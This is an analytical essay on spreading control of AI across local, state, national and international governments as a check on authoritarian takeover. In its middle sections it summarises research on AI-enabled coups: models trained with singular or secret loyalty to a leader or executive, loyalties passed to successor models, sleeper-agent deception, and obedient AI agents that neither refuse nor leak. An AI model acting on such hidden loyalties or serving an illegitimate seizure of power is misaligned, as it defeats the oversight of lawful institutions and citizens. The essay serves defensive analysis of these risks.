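# Distributing control of AI across levels of government as a safeguard against authoritarian takeover

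## The claim and the terms it needs

In most large democracies, several levels of government share public power. A city may run schools and a police force, a state or province may run courts and prisons, and a national government runs the army and collects most of the taxes. A few international bodies also make rules for governments. Distributing control of artificial intelligence (AI) across levels of government means giving each level its own AI systems, data and machines, and some say over how AI may be used, so that no national leader commands all of it. The aim is to guard against an authoritarian takeover, in which one leader or a small group gains control of a national government beyond what the law allows (central capture, for short).

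In the strongest version of the claim, a would-be autocrat in a country with one government has to win over or defeat the people who run the capital: ministers, generals, senior judges and whoever counts the votes. If dozens of other governments hire their own police, choose their own judges and count the votes themselves, the autocrat has to do the same in each of them, against officials the capital cannot dismiss. By the time the third or fourth government has fallen, the others have had a warning.

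Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020), in *Federalism for the Worst Case*, make this case for the United States. They observe that authoritarian movements abroad have often targeted courts, police and election offices, most of which belong to states and localities in the United States. The federal government cannot appoint or remove state officials or order them to carry out federal programmes, and these limits seem to hold even in an emergency. They cite the legal scholar Eric Posner, who wrote that a dictator would have to "punch through the walls created by the federal system" and doubted that anyone could.

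Landau and his co-authors are more guarded. They think a determined president with support in Congress would probably succeed in the end. Dispersed officials slow the leader down, and the delay may give an opposition time to regroup, or last until the leader loses an election. The defensible claim is therefore that distributing control hinders and delays a takeover, not that a federation cannot become a dictatorship.

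According to Kirkus Reviews' *COUP D'ETAT by Edward Luttwak*, Luttwak's study of how to carry out a coup similarly lists centralised government among the preconditions for an effective one, along with economic backwardness, a small politically active class and substantial freedom from foreign control.

### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

A coup is an illegal seizure of national power, usually a sudden one. Researchers who count coups need a narrower definition. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, include only illegal and overt attempts to unseat the chief executive, made by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite. An attempt counts even if nobody dies, and it counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. In the Mauritanian coup of 2005, for example,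 the military brought down the Taya regime, and the coup's leaders barred members of the military from running in the elections that followed.

The totals depend heavily on the definition. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, includes conspiracies and lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 were realised coups.

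In a self-coup, the leader already in office breaks the law. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 such events because they were not attempts to overthrow the sitting leader. But self-coups matter at least as much as ordinary coups to the question of AI and central capture, because a sitting leader starts with lawful command of the army and the national bureaucracy.

A recent example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission. He said that "anti-state forces" behind the opposition were paralysing the country, and he alleged election fraud. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls these reasons groundless and classes the declaration as an attempted self-coup, in which an incumbent uses illegal means to paralyse other state institutions. Lawmakers climbed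 walls and pushed past soldiers to reach the chamber, where all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it.

A Seoul court sentenced Yoon Suk Yeol to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. His lawyers complained of procedural violations and an inconsistent ruling, according to *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026). Yoon maintains that his decree was a lawful use of presidential power. A ruling on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* (UA.News, relaying the Korea Herald).

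The resistance to Yoon came from lawmakers, staff and citizens at a single building in the capital, so this was not a success for lower governments. South Korea has no states with guaranteed powers, and Yoon's proclamation banned the work of local councils as well as that of the National Assembly. According to GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, the attempt failed because of a delay in moving the troops and a quick, united response, and a less amateurish attempt might have worked. The claim is meant to address roughly this situation, in which the outcome depended heavily on who reached one chamber first.

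Democratic backsliding is slower. Elected leaders dismantle democratic checks piece by piece, extending their control over the courts, the press and the running of elections. Since the 1990s, more democracies have turned into autocracies this way than through coups, according to Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak's *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (2024). Their examples include Venezuela, where voters elected Hugo Chávez in 1998 and he and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, built an autocracy.

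The distinction matters because delay is usually more useful against a coup than against a gradual takeover. A coup that stalls may collapse within a day, as Yoon's did. A leader who is content to take ten years can tolerate long delays, unless there is an election in the meantime and the votes are still counted honestly. Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq, whom Landau and colleagues set out to answer, argue that the US constitution protects well against sudden breakdown but poorly against many forms of gradual erosion.

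### Federations, levels and branches

A federation is a country whose constitution guarantees its states or provinces powers of their own. A unitary state gives no such guarantee. It may still be highly decentralised, with local offices running clinics, schools and police stations, but the national government can usually take those powers back by changing an ordinary law or replacing the office-holders.

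Protection from a national leader requires a separate chain of command, meaning a line of authority over officials, forces or machines that does not run through that leader. Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin have argued that a country can have the usual benefits of federalism through decentralisation alone. They may well be right about efficiency or policy experiments, but their argument is much less convincing about protection from the leader, because a local manager whom the capital can sack ultimately answers to the capital.

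A country's official label is a poor guide to whether such a line exists. Venezuela was a federation, but central authorities appointed its governors until the reforms of 1989 to 1993 introduced direct elections. Brazil has powerful governors, but a national electoral court oversees its elections, whereas in the United States the states run them. So one has to ask the question separately for each power, which may be part of why Kaufman and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between federalism as such and backsliding.

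Dividing power between levels of government also differs from dividing it between branches. The legislature, executive and courts are branches of one government, while a national government and a state government are two governments, each with its own branches. The classical statement of this distinction is James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, printed in a New York newspaper in February 1788 during the campaign to ratify the US constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship, but the internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison wrote that in a "single republic" the people hand all their power to one government, and only its division into branches guards against usurpation. In America's "compound republic" they first divide power between two distinct governments and then divide each share among branches, which Madison said gives the people's rights a "double security".

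Earlier in the essay, Madison argued that for the division of power to hold, those who run each branch need both the constitutional means to resist encroachment and personal motives to do so, hence his line about ambition counteracting ambition. The same requirements apply to levels of government. A state with no police, courts or money lacks the means, and a governor who owes their career to the president's party may lack the motive. Madison wrote before modern parties existed. Kaufman and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from modern cases, that the states need real authority and enough of them must be run by people independent of the leader.

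He did not idealise small governments either. He thought Rhode Island on its own would suffer repeated oppression by local majorities. He expected each level of government to control the other.

Hamilton had described how this would work a few weeks earlier, in *The Federalist 28* (December 1787). He begins with a state whose districts have no governments of their own. If its rulers become usurpers, the districts have no institutions to organise through, and citizens must take up arms "without concert, without system, without resource". The usurpers have the forms of legal authority and can crush opposition before it grows.

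In a confederacy, by contrast, the people have two governments and can use either against the other. "Power being almost always the rival of power", each government will be ready to check the other's usurpations, and the people decide the contest by supporting one side. State legislatures have better information than private citizens and can see danger at a distance. They already control civil offices and enjoy public confidence, so they can organize opposition and coordinate it with other states. If a federal army subdues one state, distant states can resist with fresh forces, and the first may rise again once the army leaves to fight them.

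Hamilton was an advocate, answering people who feared that the new national government would keep a standing army, and he offered little evidence for calling the protection "complete" and an "axiom". He added the condition that citizens must understand their rights and be willing to defend them. He ended by reasoning that a country's resources limit the size of its army, and that the population that could resist grows with those resources. This was sensible when armies consisted of people, but it is less obviously true if AI can replace soldiers and officials.

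The idea later spread beyond the United States. Kaufman and colleagues report that the designers of West Germany's postwar constitution believed an entrenched federal division of powers was crucial to keeping the country from falling back into dictatorship. This is good evidence of what the designers intended, but not of how much West Germany's later stability came from federalism rather than from other changes.

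### What there is to distribute

The founders could talk about armies, courts and taxes. "Control of AI" is vaguer, and proposals to share it out can mean quite different things. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, draw on federalism and the separation of powers to propose dividing power among four "societal actors": people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems themselves. They sort power by the kind of influence it gives (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical). That is useful for tracing effects. For deciding which government should have what, it is easier to list things that a government can own, operate or decide, and there are five:

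- models, the trained AI systems themselves, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines;
- compute, the chips and data centres on which AI systems are trained and run;
- data, the records that make a system useful for governing a particular population;
- AI-run forces and administration, from armed drones to the software that assesses taxes or pays benefits;
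- authority to make rules for AI, which covers what others may build, buy and use.

A government can have some of these without the rest. For example, a state police force might own its drones outright, but if their software has to check in every day with a server that the national government controls, the national government can ground them.

The table lists typical holders in a federation. The local and state entries follow the United States most closely, and other countries differ.

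| | Local | State or province | National | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Licences for commercial models | Commercial licences and some open-weight models | Commercial models adapted for defence and intelligence | A few models from joint research projects |
| Compute | Office servers and rented cloud capacity | State data centres and public university clusters | National laboratory supercomputers and military data centres | Jointly funded supercomputers, as in the European Union |
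| Data | School, property and city police records | Voter rolls, driving licences and court files | Tax, border and intelligence records | Shared police notices and statistics |
| AI-run forces and administration | Police drones and city-service software | State police systems and benefits software | Military drones and national tax systems | Surveillance drones of military alliances |
| Authority to make rules | Purchasing rules and limits on city use | State statutes and state purchasing rules | National statutes and export controls | Treaties and European Union law |

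The columns are far from equal. Lower governments have a good deal of data and some authority to make rules, but the national government controls the most powerful systems, especially military ones. The current division would therefore not give a state anything like the independent force that Hamilton had in mind.

The table has no column for companies, and this is the largest gap in the claim. The claim concerns the capture of governments, but private companies build and hold most of the leading AI models and own much of the compute on which governments run them. Many of the cells above describe something that a government rents. If fifty states license the same model from one supplier, a fault in that model, a hidden instruction or a cancelled contract would affect all of them at once, even though they are legally separate governments. This is called correlated failure, meaning that several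 units fail together from one cause. A company's leaders might also seek power for themselves or put their systems at a president's disposal, and dividing authority between Washington and the states does not by itself prevent either.

The claim also assumes that different levels of government have some independent authority. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies because, they argue, federalism and checks and balances need a government structure that can distribute power. If one party already appoints the officials at every level, giving each level its own AI would mostly give that party more tools.

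## How AI removes a ruler's need for human cooperation

A ruler needs other people to carry out orders. Soldiers have to turn up, clerks have to find names and addresses, and workers have to keep the economy running and pay taxes. Any of them can refuse, stall, leak the order to a newspaper or do the job badly, and this limits dictators as well as elected leaders.

The idea that machines might remove a ruler's need for human cooperation is older than modern AI. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, cited a prediction that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was badly wrong, which is a reason for caution about newer ones, but her argument didn't depend on the date. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes her point that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret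 police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change that, by letting "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he pleased.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government depends on its population because it needs people to staff the police, intelligence services and military that keep it in power. If it does too much harm to the people from whom it recruits, its own forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Those forces can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or individually. Automating them weakens both constraints, and AI surveillance may let a government break up protests before they grow.

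AI could also reduce a ruler's need for citizens' taxes. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens than governments that tax them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI businesses. They also think governments will want to automate for reasons such as cutting costs and keeping up with rival countries. A leader could therefore inherit an obedient administration even if nobody had automated it to make a takeover possible.

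Coup leaders have needed wider cooperation even after seizing power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that met so much dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers had seized the state, but the country didn't function without the cooperation of the rest of the population. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace that cooperation.

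### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the most detailed version of the threat and identifies three risk factors. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its argument relies on scenarios, and there is little to measure yet, so each step needs checking for plausibility.

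Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce obeys one leader or a small group, even against the law. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since there will be pressure to make government AI follow the law, but its military scenario shows how that pressure could fail. As tension with a rival power rises, the armed forces buy robots that can replace soldiers. The head of state, their lawful commander, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup.

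The question the developers skipped is hard because the authorities in a constitutional crisis disagree about what the law is, and a robot that judges for itself may worry generals as much as one that obeys blindly. Davidson says current US law might allow robots that simply follow the president, but he thinks this would fit poorly with the Constitution, which was evidently meant to limit presidential control of the military.

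A leader would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson thinks it might be enough for a tenth of the forces to be loyal machines if the rest did nothing during the confusion of a coup. This argument relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a struggle over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most will side with whoever they think is winning. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won.

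AI could be designed to refuse such orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, highlights a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This is evidence that at least one large developer wants to preserve something like human refusal. It doesn't show that the models would refuse under pressure, and a government could buy AI from a company with no such rule.

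Another objection is that an army loyal to a single leader requires AI that reliably does what its owner wants, and researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that. Davidson replies that the leader only has to believe the AI is loyal. A coup could succeed with machines that merely appeared obedient, and the leader might lose control of them afterwards.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is covertly disposed to serve someone other than its apparent user. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive of an AI company, because a president can often demand loyalty openly. In its scenario, a chief executive first replaces engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the company's models design or run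 military equipment. The armed forces may test the equipment carefully and still miss the loyalty, because it entered the company's models years before they bought the equipment.

Researchers have built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. But Forethought described the deception achievable in 2025 as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. It expects this to become easier once AI does most AI research, since fewer people will be watching. Detection will improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or may not have access to the training data and the inner workings of the models.

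Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs, or a government decision to merge AI development into one national project, could reduce the number of leading developers. Within each developer, security rules could bar most employees from the strongest models, while automation replaces researchers who would otherwise have needed them. Those who still had access could use AI to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign against opponents who have nothing comparable. Forethought therefore wants several independent bodies to share the strongest capabilities.

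Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. He says its obvious use is to get advice on installing loyal AI across the government and army. Exclusive access could also help an executive plant hidden loyalties that nobody else's tools can find. Forethought therefore argues that the three risks together are more dangerous than they would be if they were independent.

### What AI adds to presidential power

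AI could greatly increase a US president's power even without a coup. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes five ways this could happen, mostly within existing constitutional law.

Rozenshtein begins with emergencies. Presidents gain extra powers during them and courts usually defer, so the main limit on those powers has been that emergencies were rare and eventually ended. AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could make the threat permanent. He imagines a crisis that passes in 48 hours and leaves behind a surveillance system that nobody switches off.

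Rozenshtein's second mechanism is total enforcement. There are far more offences than officials can pursue, so police and prosecutors choose which cases to take, and legislatures set harsh penalties assuming that most minor offenders will escape them. If AI can detect every violation, a president could act on all of them and claim to be carrying out the law faithfully. Rozenshtein concedes that this might be more consistent and accurate than human judgement. Forethought worries about selective enforcement, in which a leader uses the extra capacity mainly against political opponents.

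He also expects presidents to dominate public information. The First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech. In practice, the cost of staff limited how much the government could say, but AI could write a different message for every voter at almost no cost.

He describes the use of AI in national security as a "double black box," a phrase he borrows from the law professor Ashley Deeks. Even the designers of an AI system may be unable to explain its decisions, and official secrecy keeps outsiders from examining them. A cyber operation might also be over in minutes, before Congress knows it has started.

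Direct control of the bureaucracy is the mechanism closest to singular loyalty. The federal government has nearly three million employees, and no president can know what they are all doing. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders in the Oval Office and "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein suggests that an administration could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check every memo against the president's likely wishes. He points to an early step in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration body, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email about resignation and returning to the office. The department later used AI to assess whether employees' work was "mission critical". Rozenshtein worries that the same tools could be used to assess loyalty or dissent.

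DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. He argues that the larger gain would come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office, which would advise the president directly. A president could use both models. Rozenshtein's takes discretion away from the official who applies a rule, and DiNapoli's makes the president less dependent on advisers who might say that a plan is illegal.

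*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents that can do most of a civil servant's computer work. A human official may refuse an unlawful order because the law protects that refusal, a later government might prosecute them for obeying, or they find the order repugnant. O'Keefe et al. expect developers to optimise government AI for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. They also expect fewer leaks. Many scandals, including the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, came to light because an insider spoke up, and an AI system built to protect secrets won't do that by default.

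AI agents also make it harder for people outside the government to stop it. The agents may finish an action before a judge can block it, leaving victims to seek compensation afterwards. They can also act online without revealing that they belong to the government, so a victim may not know whom to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue more broadly that AI, as currently developed, is a "centralizing technology". Skills and knowledge are spread across millions of people, which makes them much harder to take control of than data centres and trained models. O'Keefe and colleagues don't oppose government AI, and they accept that an elected president who can carry out a programme has democratic advantages. Most of their proposed research concerns Congress, the courts and watchdogs within the executive branch. They discuss state governments mainly as possible abusers of AI, so they largely leave open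 what their argument means for a state that wants to resist the federal government.

### How advanced the AI has to be

Rozenshtein says that all five mechanisms are possible "with today's tools", or at least within a few years. Forethought assumes AI far more capable than any available in 2025. Such AI could outperform the best human experts at strategy and cyber attack, and control robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

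The two accounts describe different uses of AI, so they conflict less than they appear to. Present tools can monitor officials, sort their messages and assign their next tasks. They can also reduce the number of staff needed. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a Defense Department system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000. Those 20 people can still refuse to cooperate, whereas Forethought describes a point at which AI has replaced everyone whose cooperation a ruler would need.

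Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI was still well short of removing a ruler's need for human cooperation in government. In May, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the best AI systems had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch, perhaps because of technical limits or bureaucratic inertia. This is only mildly reassuring, because they were describing adoption, which in government usually lags behind what the technology can do, and they thought existing systems could already produce many of the dangers. DiNapoli reported in January that the military had released its own generative AI service, GenAI.mil, and that senior army officers had begun using AI in their decisions.

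AI will probably be able to replace office workers much sooner than soldiers or police. Software alone can take over a records department, but arresting someone requires a robot that can climb stairs and deal with a frightened family. Forethought says that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. If clerks are replaced first, a leader will still depend on human police and soldiers for some time, perhaps a long time.

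### Two opposite effects on lower governments

Automation at the centre makes refusal by a state or city more important in one way and less effective in another.

At present, an unlawful order from a national ruler needs the cooperation of many officials in the capital, and a governor's resistance is one obstacle among several. If AI systems replace the lawyers, analysts and officers who might have refused, that resistance becomes more important, because most of the remaining people able to refuse will work outside the national government. State officials work for state governments and answer to state voters, so automating a national ministry doesn't remove them.

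Much of a lower government's influence comes from the help it supplies. A national government may rely on local police for arrests and on state agencies for records because it lacks enough people of its own. With plentiful AI labour, it can do more of the work itself, so a state that withdraws its help causes less delay.

Immigration enforcement shows both effects. It is a clear case of one government wanting another's help, though it is a lawful national function and using AI for it is not in itself a step towards dictatorship. A national agency may depend on local police and records. County jails tell it whom they are holding and transfer those people directly to its custody, and state offices supply addresses and photographs. If a city stops cooperating, the agency has to find each person itself.

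Suppose, for illustration, that the agency has 1,000 officers, and that one officer needs half a working day to collect someone from a jail but five days to find and arrest the same person elsewhere. If every local government helps, the agency can detain 2,000 people a day. Refusal by all of them would cut that by nine-tenths, to 200, without anyone having to confront a federal officer.

AI could take over the searching and paperwork. Rozenshtein imagines the Department of Homeland Security building a single system that identifies every visa overstay and issues the enforcement orders automatically. It could draw on cameras, financial records and social media. A state might refuse to share its driving licence photographs, but Clearview AI already offers police more than 60 billion images. If AI cuts the officer time needed for an arrest away from a jail to one day, the agency can detain 1,000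 people a day without local help. Local refusal would still halve the total, but that is a much smaller reduction than without AI.

In this middle stage the agency still needs its 1,000 officers. Some may hesitate over a particular arrest or tell a reporter about an illegal one, although AI supervision would make both riskier. If robots eventually make the arrests, that check disappears too. The number of detentions then depends on how many machines and detention places the government can pay for. The city's refusal may then be the only one left, and it makes little difference to the result.

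While AI mainly monitors and directs human staff, lower governments probably become more important as a safeguard, because the central government still needs their help and does not supervise their employees. Once AI can replace the staff, withholding help probably becomes a much weaker defence. In the United States, the anti-commandeering rule bars the federal government from ordering state officials to run its programmes. This protects a state's right to withhold help, but that right gives the state less leverage if the federal government can use AI instead.

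Some powers should keep their value for longer. A president with a million AI clerks still has no lawful authority to certify a state's election result or decide a case in a state court. The president could ignore the state, but would then be openly breaking the law and might need force to succeed. The amount of force needed depends on whether the state has police or troops who answer to it, and whether the president controls enough machines to overpower them. Forethought's proposed rule that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup addresses the president's control of machines.

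A governor's refusal also has little effect if the state has handed its police dispatch and election work to the same AI systems that the national government uses, which would be another case of correlated failure.

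## How separate governments obstruct a takeover

Separate governments can obstruct a takeover in four main ways. They increase the number of places a leader has to control, and the leader can't dismiss the officials who run them. They also give rivals somewhere to organise and build a reputation. And when one government resists in public, the others learn that they wouldn't be resisting alone.

### More places to control

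Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* (1968) describes a coup as plotters infiltrating a small but vital part of the state and using it to cut the government off from the rest. A few battalions can't occupy a whole country, so the plotters seize the ministries and the broadcasting station, arrest a few people, and count on officials elsewhere to keep following instructions from the capital out of habit. Luttwak therefore treats centralised government as a precondition for a coup. A coup may still be possible where there are several political centres, but the plotters must identify and deal with each one.

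Taking over more centres of power requires more plotters, any of whom might reveal the plot. If each plotter had a 2% chance of doing so, a plot with 20 members would stay secret about two times in three, while one with 100 members would stay secret about one time in eight.

An elected leader has a similar problem with courts, police, prosecutors and election offices. A captured prosecutor is useful even without convictions, because a corruption charge can use up an opposition politician's money and time, and often bars them from standing for office while the case lasts. In the US, most judges and police work for states and localities. Landau and colleagues report that states employed more than 11,600 trial and appeal judges in 2010, compared with 860 federal judgeships. They also report that state and local police agencies had more than 1.1 million employees in 2008, including some civilians,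 compared with about 120,000 full-time federal officers.

These figures measure who does the work, which is only a rough guide to how hard a takeover would be. A president wouldn't need thousands of judges to jail a few hundred opponents, and 120,000 officers is a large force if it only has to act in a few cities.

After the 2020 presidential election, Donald Trump said that widespread fraud had deprived him of victory. *Federalism, Democracy, and the 2020 Election* (Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman, 2021) says that he cited no credible evidence for this. He and his lawyers pressed state and local officials to change the results or refuse to certify them. Trump met Michigan's leading legislators at the White House and telephoned an election official in one Michigan county. He had to approach these officials separately because no national office counted the votes. The paper says that more direct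 federal control of elections would probably have made the crisis far worse.

Most democracies rely instead on a national election commission or tribunal that the constitution insulates from politicians. This can work well, and Landau and colleagues note that Mexico's electoral tribunal has received credit for helping the country out of authoritarian rule. But a patient leader then has only one body to fill with allies. Landau and colleagues argue that Poland's Law and Justice party did this to both the election commission and the Constitutional Court, although the party described its changes to the courts as overdue reform. Law and Justice still lost power after the 2023 election, so controlling these bodies doesn't always keep a party in power. Landau and colleagues would prefer to keep election offices dispersed while insulating them better from parties.

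### Officials the leader cannot dismiss

A large bureaucracy gives little protection if the leader can replace its officials. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that fascism is unlikely in the United States because the federal bureaucracy is too large and unwieldy for anyone to control. Landau and colleagues reply that the civil service owes much of its independence to statutes and executive orders, which a president with a friendly Congress could undo. Turkey had a large bureaucracy with a long tradition of autonomy, but in the year after the failed coup of 2016, its government dismissed about 150,000 officials and jailed more than 50,000 people. The government said it was removing people linked to the coup, but Landau and colleagues call many of the terrorism charges against civil servants dubious.

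Federal judges are also less secure than they look. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt proposed a law that would have let him expand the Supreme Court from nine justices to fifteen. Most scholars think it would have been constitutional. The Senate rejected it, even though his party had a large majority there.

A president and Congress acting together have much less power over state courts than over federal ones. They could move some cases to federal courts and widen federal review of state rulings, but they couldn't add judges to a state court, remove its judges or cut its budget. A state's highest court normally makes the final decision on what the state's law means. Mexico had state courts under its twentieth-century authoritarian regime, but federal judges could review almost any state ruling because they treated a misreading of state law as a breach of the federal constitution.

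An official who is hard to dismiss can refuse an order more safely, but still needs a reason to refuse. Dragu and Polborn (2021), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model administrators whose ruler has told them to do something illegal. Their choice depends partly on whether they expect to be punished for obeying once the ruler has gone, and partly on what they expect other administrators to do.

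Independent states could affect both expectations, although this goes beyond the model. A US president can pardon federal crimes but not state crimes, so a federal officer who obeys an unlawful order may still have to worry about a state prosecutor. This threat is limited because federal officers have some immunity from state prosecution for acts within their lawful duties. Delay also helps, because the longer a takeover lasts, the more likely officials are to think that the ruler might lose.

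If enough of a state's voters admire the leader, they can gradually elect judges and sheriffs who do too. Landau and colleagues accept that their safeguard would then fail.

### Somewhere for rivals to organise

In a unitary state, the party that loses a national election may control no police, budget or civil servants until the next one. In a federation, it will probably still govern somewhere. Landau and colleagues point out that US states run by the party out of power regularly sue the federal government. Republican-led states challenged Barack Obama's health care law, and Democratic-led states challenged Donald Trump's travel ban. These were ordinary policy disputes, but the opposition would already have lawyers, money and legal standing if something worse happened.

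Local office also lets a rival show how they would use power. *Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy* (Myerson, 2006) examines this, starting with voters who can't tell which politicians are honest and who suffer some loss whenever they change leaders. If they expect any replacement to be as corrupt as the incumbent, they have no reason to make a change. The incumbent knows this and can steal without fear of being replaced. The low expectations sustain themselves because the situation is what game theorists call an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by acting differently while everyone else carries on as before.

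To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose corruption reduces voters' welfare by 30 units and changing leaders reduces it by 10. If voters give an unknown challenger a 20% chance of being honest, a change would gain them 6 units on average and lose them 10, so they keep the corrupt leader. If the challenger is a governor with a clean record and they put the chance at 60%, they would gain 18 on average, more than the 10 they lose, so they should make the change.

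When voters expect only corruption from national leaders, an honest governor stands out and may be able to win national office, which gives governors a reason to behave well. Myerson concludes that democracy can't fail consistently at both levels. He reaches a similar result for countries that introduce provincial elections before electing a national leader.

Marshfield (2011), in *Federalism and Political Competition in Emerging Democracies*, extends the argument from honesty to policy and applies it to South Africa, where the African National Congress (ANC) won between 63% and 70% of the vote in each of the first four democratic elections. He argues that provinces and cities would let other parties build a record, and that the ANC would feel less need to crush opponents it could contain in one province. The Democratic Alliance has governed the Western Cape since 2009. In 2024 the ANC lost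 its national majority and brought the Alliance into a coalition government. These results fit his argument, though the ANC also lost many votes to a new party led by a former ANC president.

There are at least two reasons not to rely too heavily on Myerson's result. A good record helps a governor only if somebody counts the national votes honestly. A governor with a strong local following may also use it to become the next strongman. Autocrats seem to understand the value of a local base. According to *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), traditional autocracies divided their privileged elites into gentry, who stayed in their home districts, and "mandarins", who moved around the provinces as administrators. An administrator who keeps moving has little chance to build a following.

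### Knowing that others will resist

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats resistance as a coordination problem among citizens, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. In Weingast's game, a ruler either respects the rights of two groups or violates them. Each group then challenges the ruler or acquiesces, without knowing the other's choice. The ruler falls only if both groups challenge.

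Suppose each group has 8 units while the ruler respects its rights. A violation takes 6 units from a group, and a challenge uses up 1 whether or not it works. If both groups challenge, they stop the violation and each has 7. If neither does, each has 2. A group that challenges alone has only 1.

There are two stable outcomes, one where both groups resist and one where neither does. A ruler who expects both to resist won't commit the violation. With these numbers, a group should resist if it thinks the other has more than a one in six chance of joining in. That condition is easy to meet with two groups, but it gets harder as the number of groups grows. If there are five groups and all of them must act, each has to believe that each of the other four is at least 64% likely to resist.

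A ruler can make the problem harder by violating only one group's rights and giving the other group 1 unit of the proceeds. The favoured group then has 9 units if it keeps quiet and 7 if it helps bring down the ruler, so in a single round it will keep quiet. Over repeated rounds, it might help if it expects to be the next victim. For that to work, the groups need to agree beforehand on which acts they will all resist, and a constitution can list those acts.

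Weingast uses England as an example. In the 1680s Charles II rewrote the charters of towns that supported his Whig opponents, and the rival Tories went along with it. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well, and the two parties combined against him in 1688. The settlement that followed set out what a monarch could not do, which made later violations easier to recognise.

Weingast's game is about citizens, but it probably fits state governments better. Fifty governors can telephone one another, and each can commit police and lawyers to a decision, neither of which millions of citizens can easily do. A governor who openly refuses an unlawful order also gives everyone else, including the leader's own officials, some evidence about who will resist.

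In Naunihal Singh's account of coups, the plotters' claim of victory matters a great deal. People believe it more easily when the only authoritative voices come from the capital. A governor who appears on television while still commanding the state police weakens that claim, even if those police would lose a battle against the army. A statement alone may not be enough, because the governor can back down from it the next day.

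Experiments modestly support the idea that communication matters. In Cason and Mui's *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2025), participants played a version of Weingast's game with one leader and two responders. When the responders couldn't communicate, leaders left them both alone only 7% of the time. Non-binding messages between the responders raised this to 25–37%, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader's decision. Leaders who could read the messages used them to choose a target, so a governor's public hesitation may also help a president choose one.

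Governments are groups of people, and groups might behave differently from individuals. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), groups that played the game repeatedly resisted about as often as individuals did, and communication still helped. But participants in a laboratory don't risk prison, and the leaders usually tried to take advantage even when communication was possible.

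### How much protection extra governments give

Suppose a leader needs to control all of *n* governments, and each falls with probability *p*, whatever happens to the others. The leader then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 50%, as an illustration, the chance of success is 50% with one government and about 3% with five.

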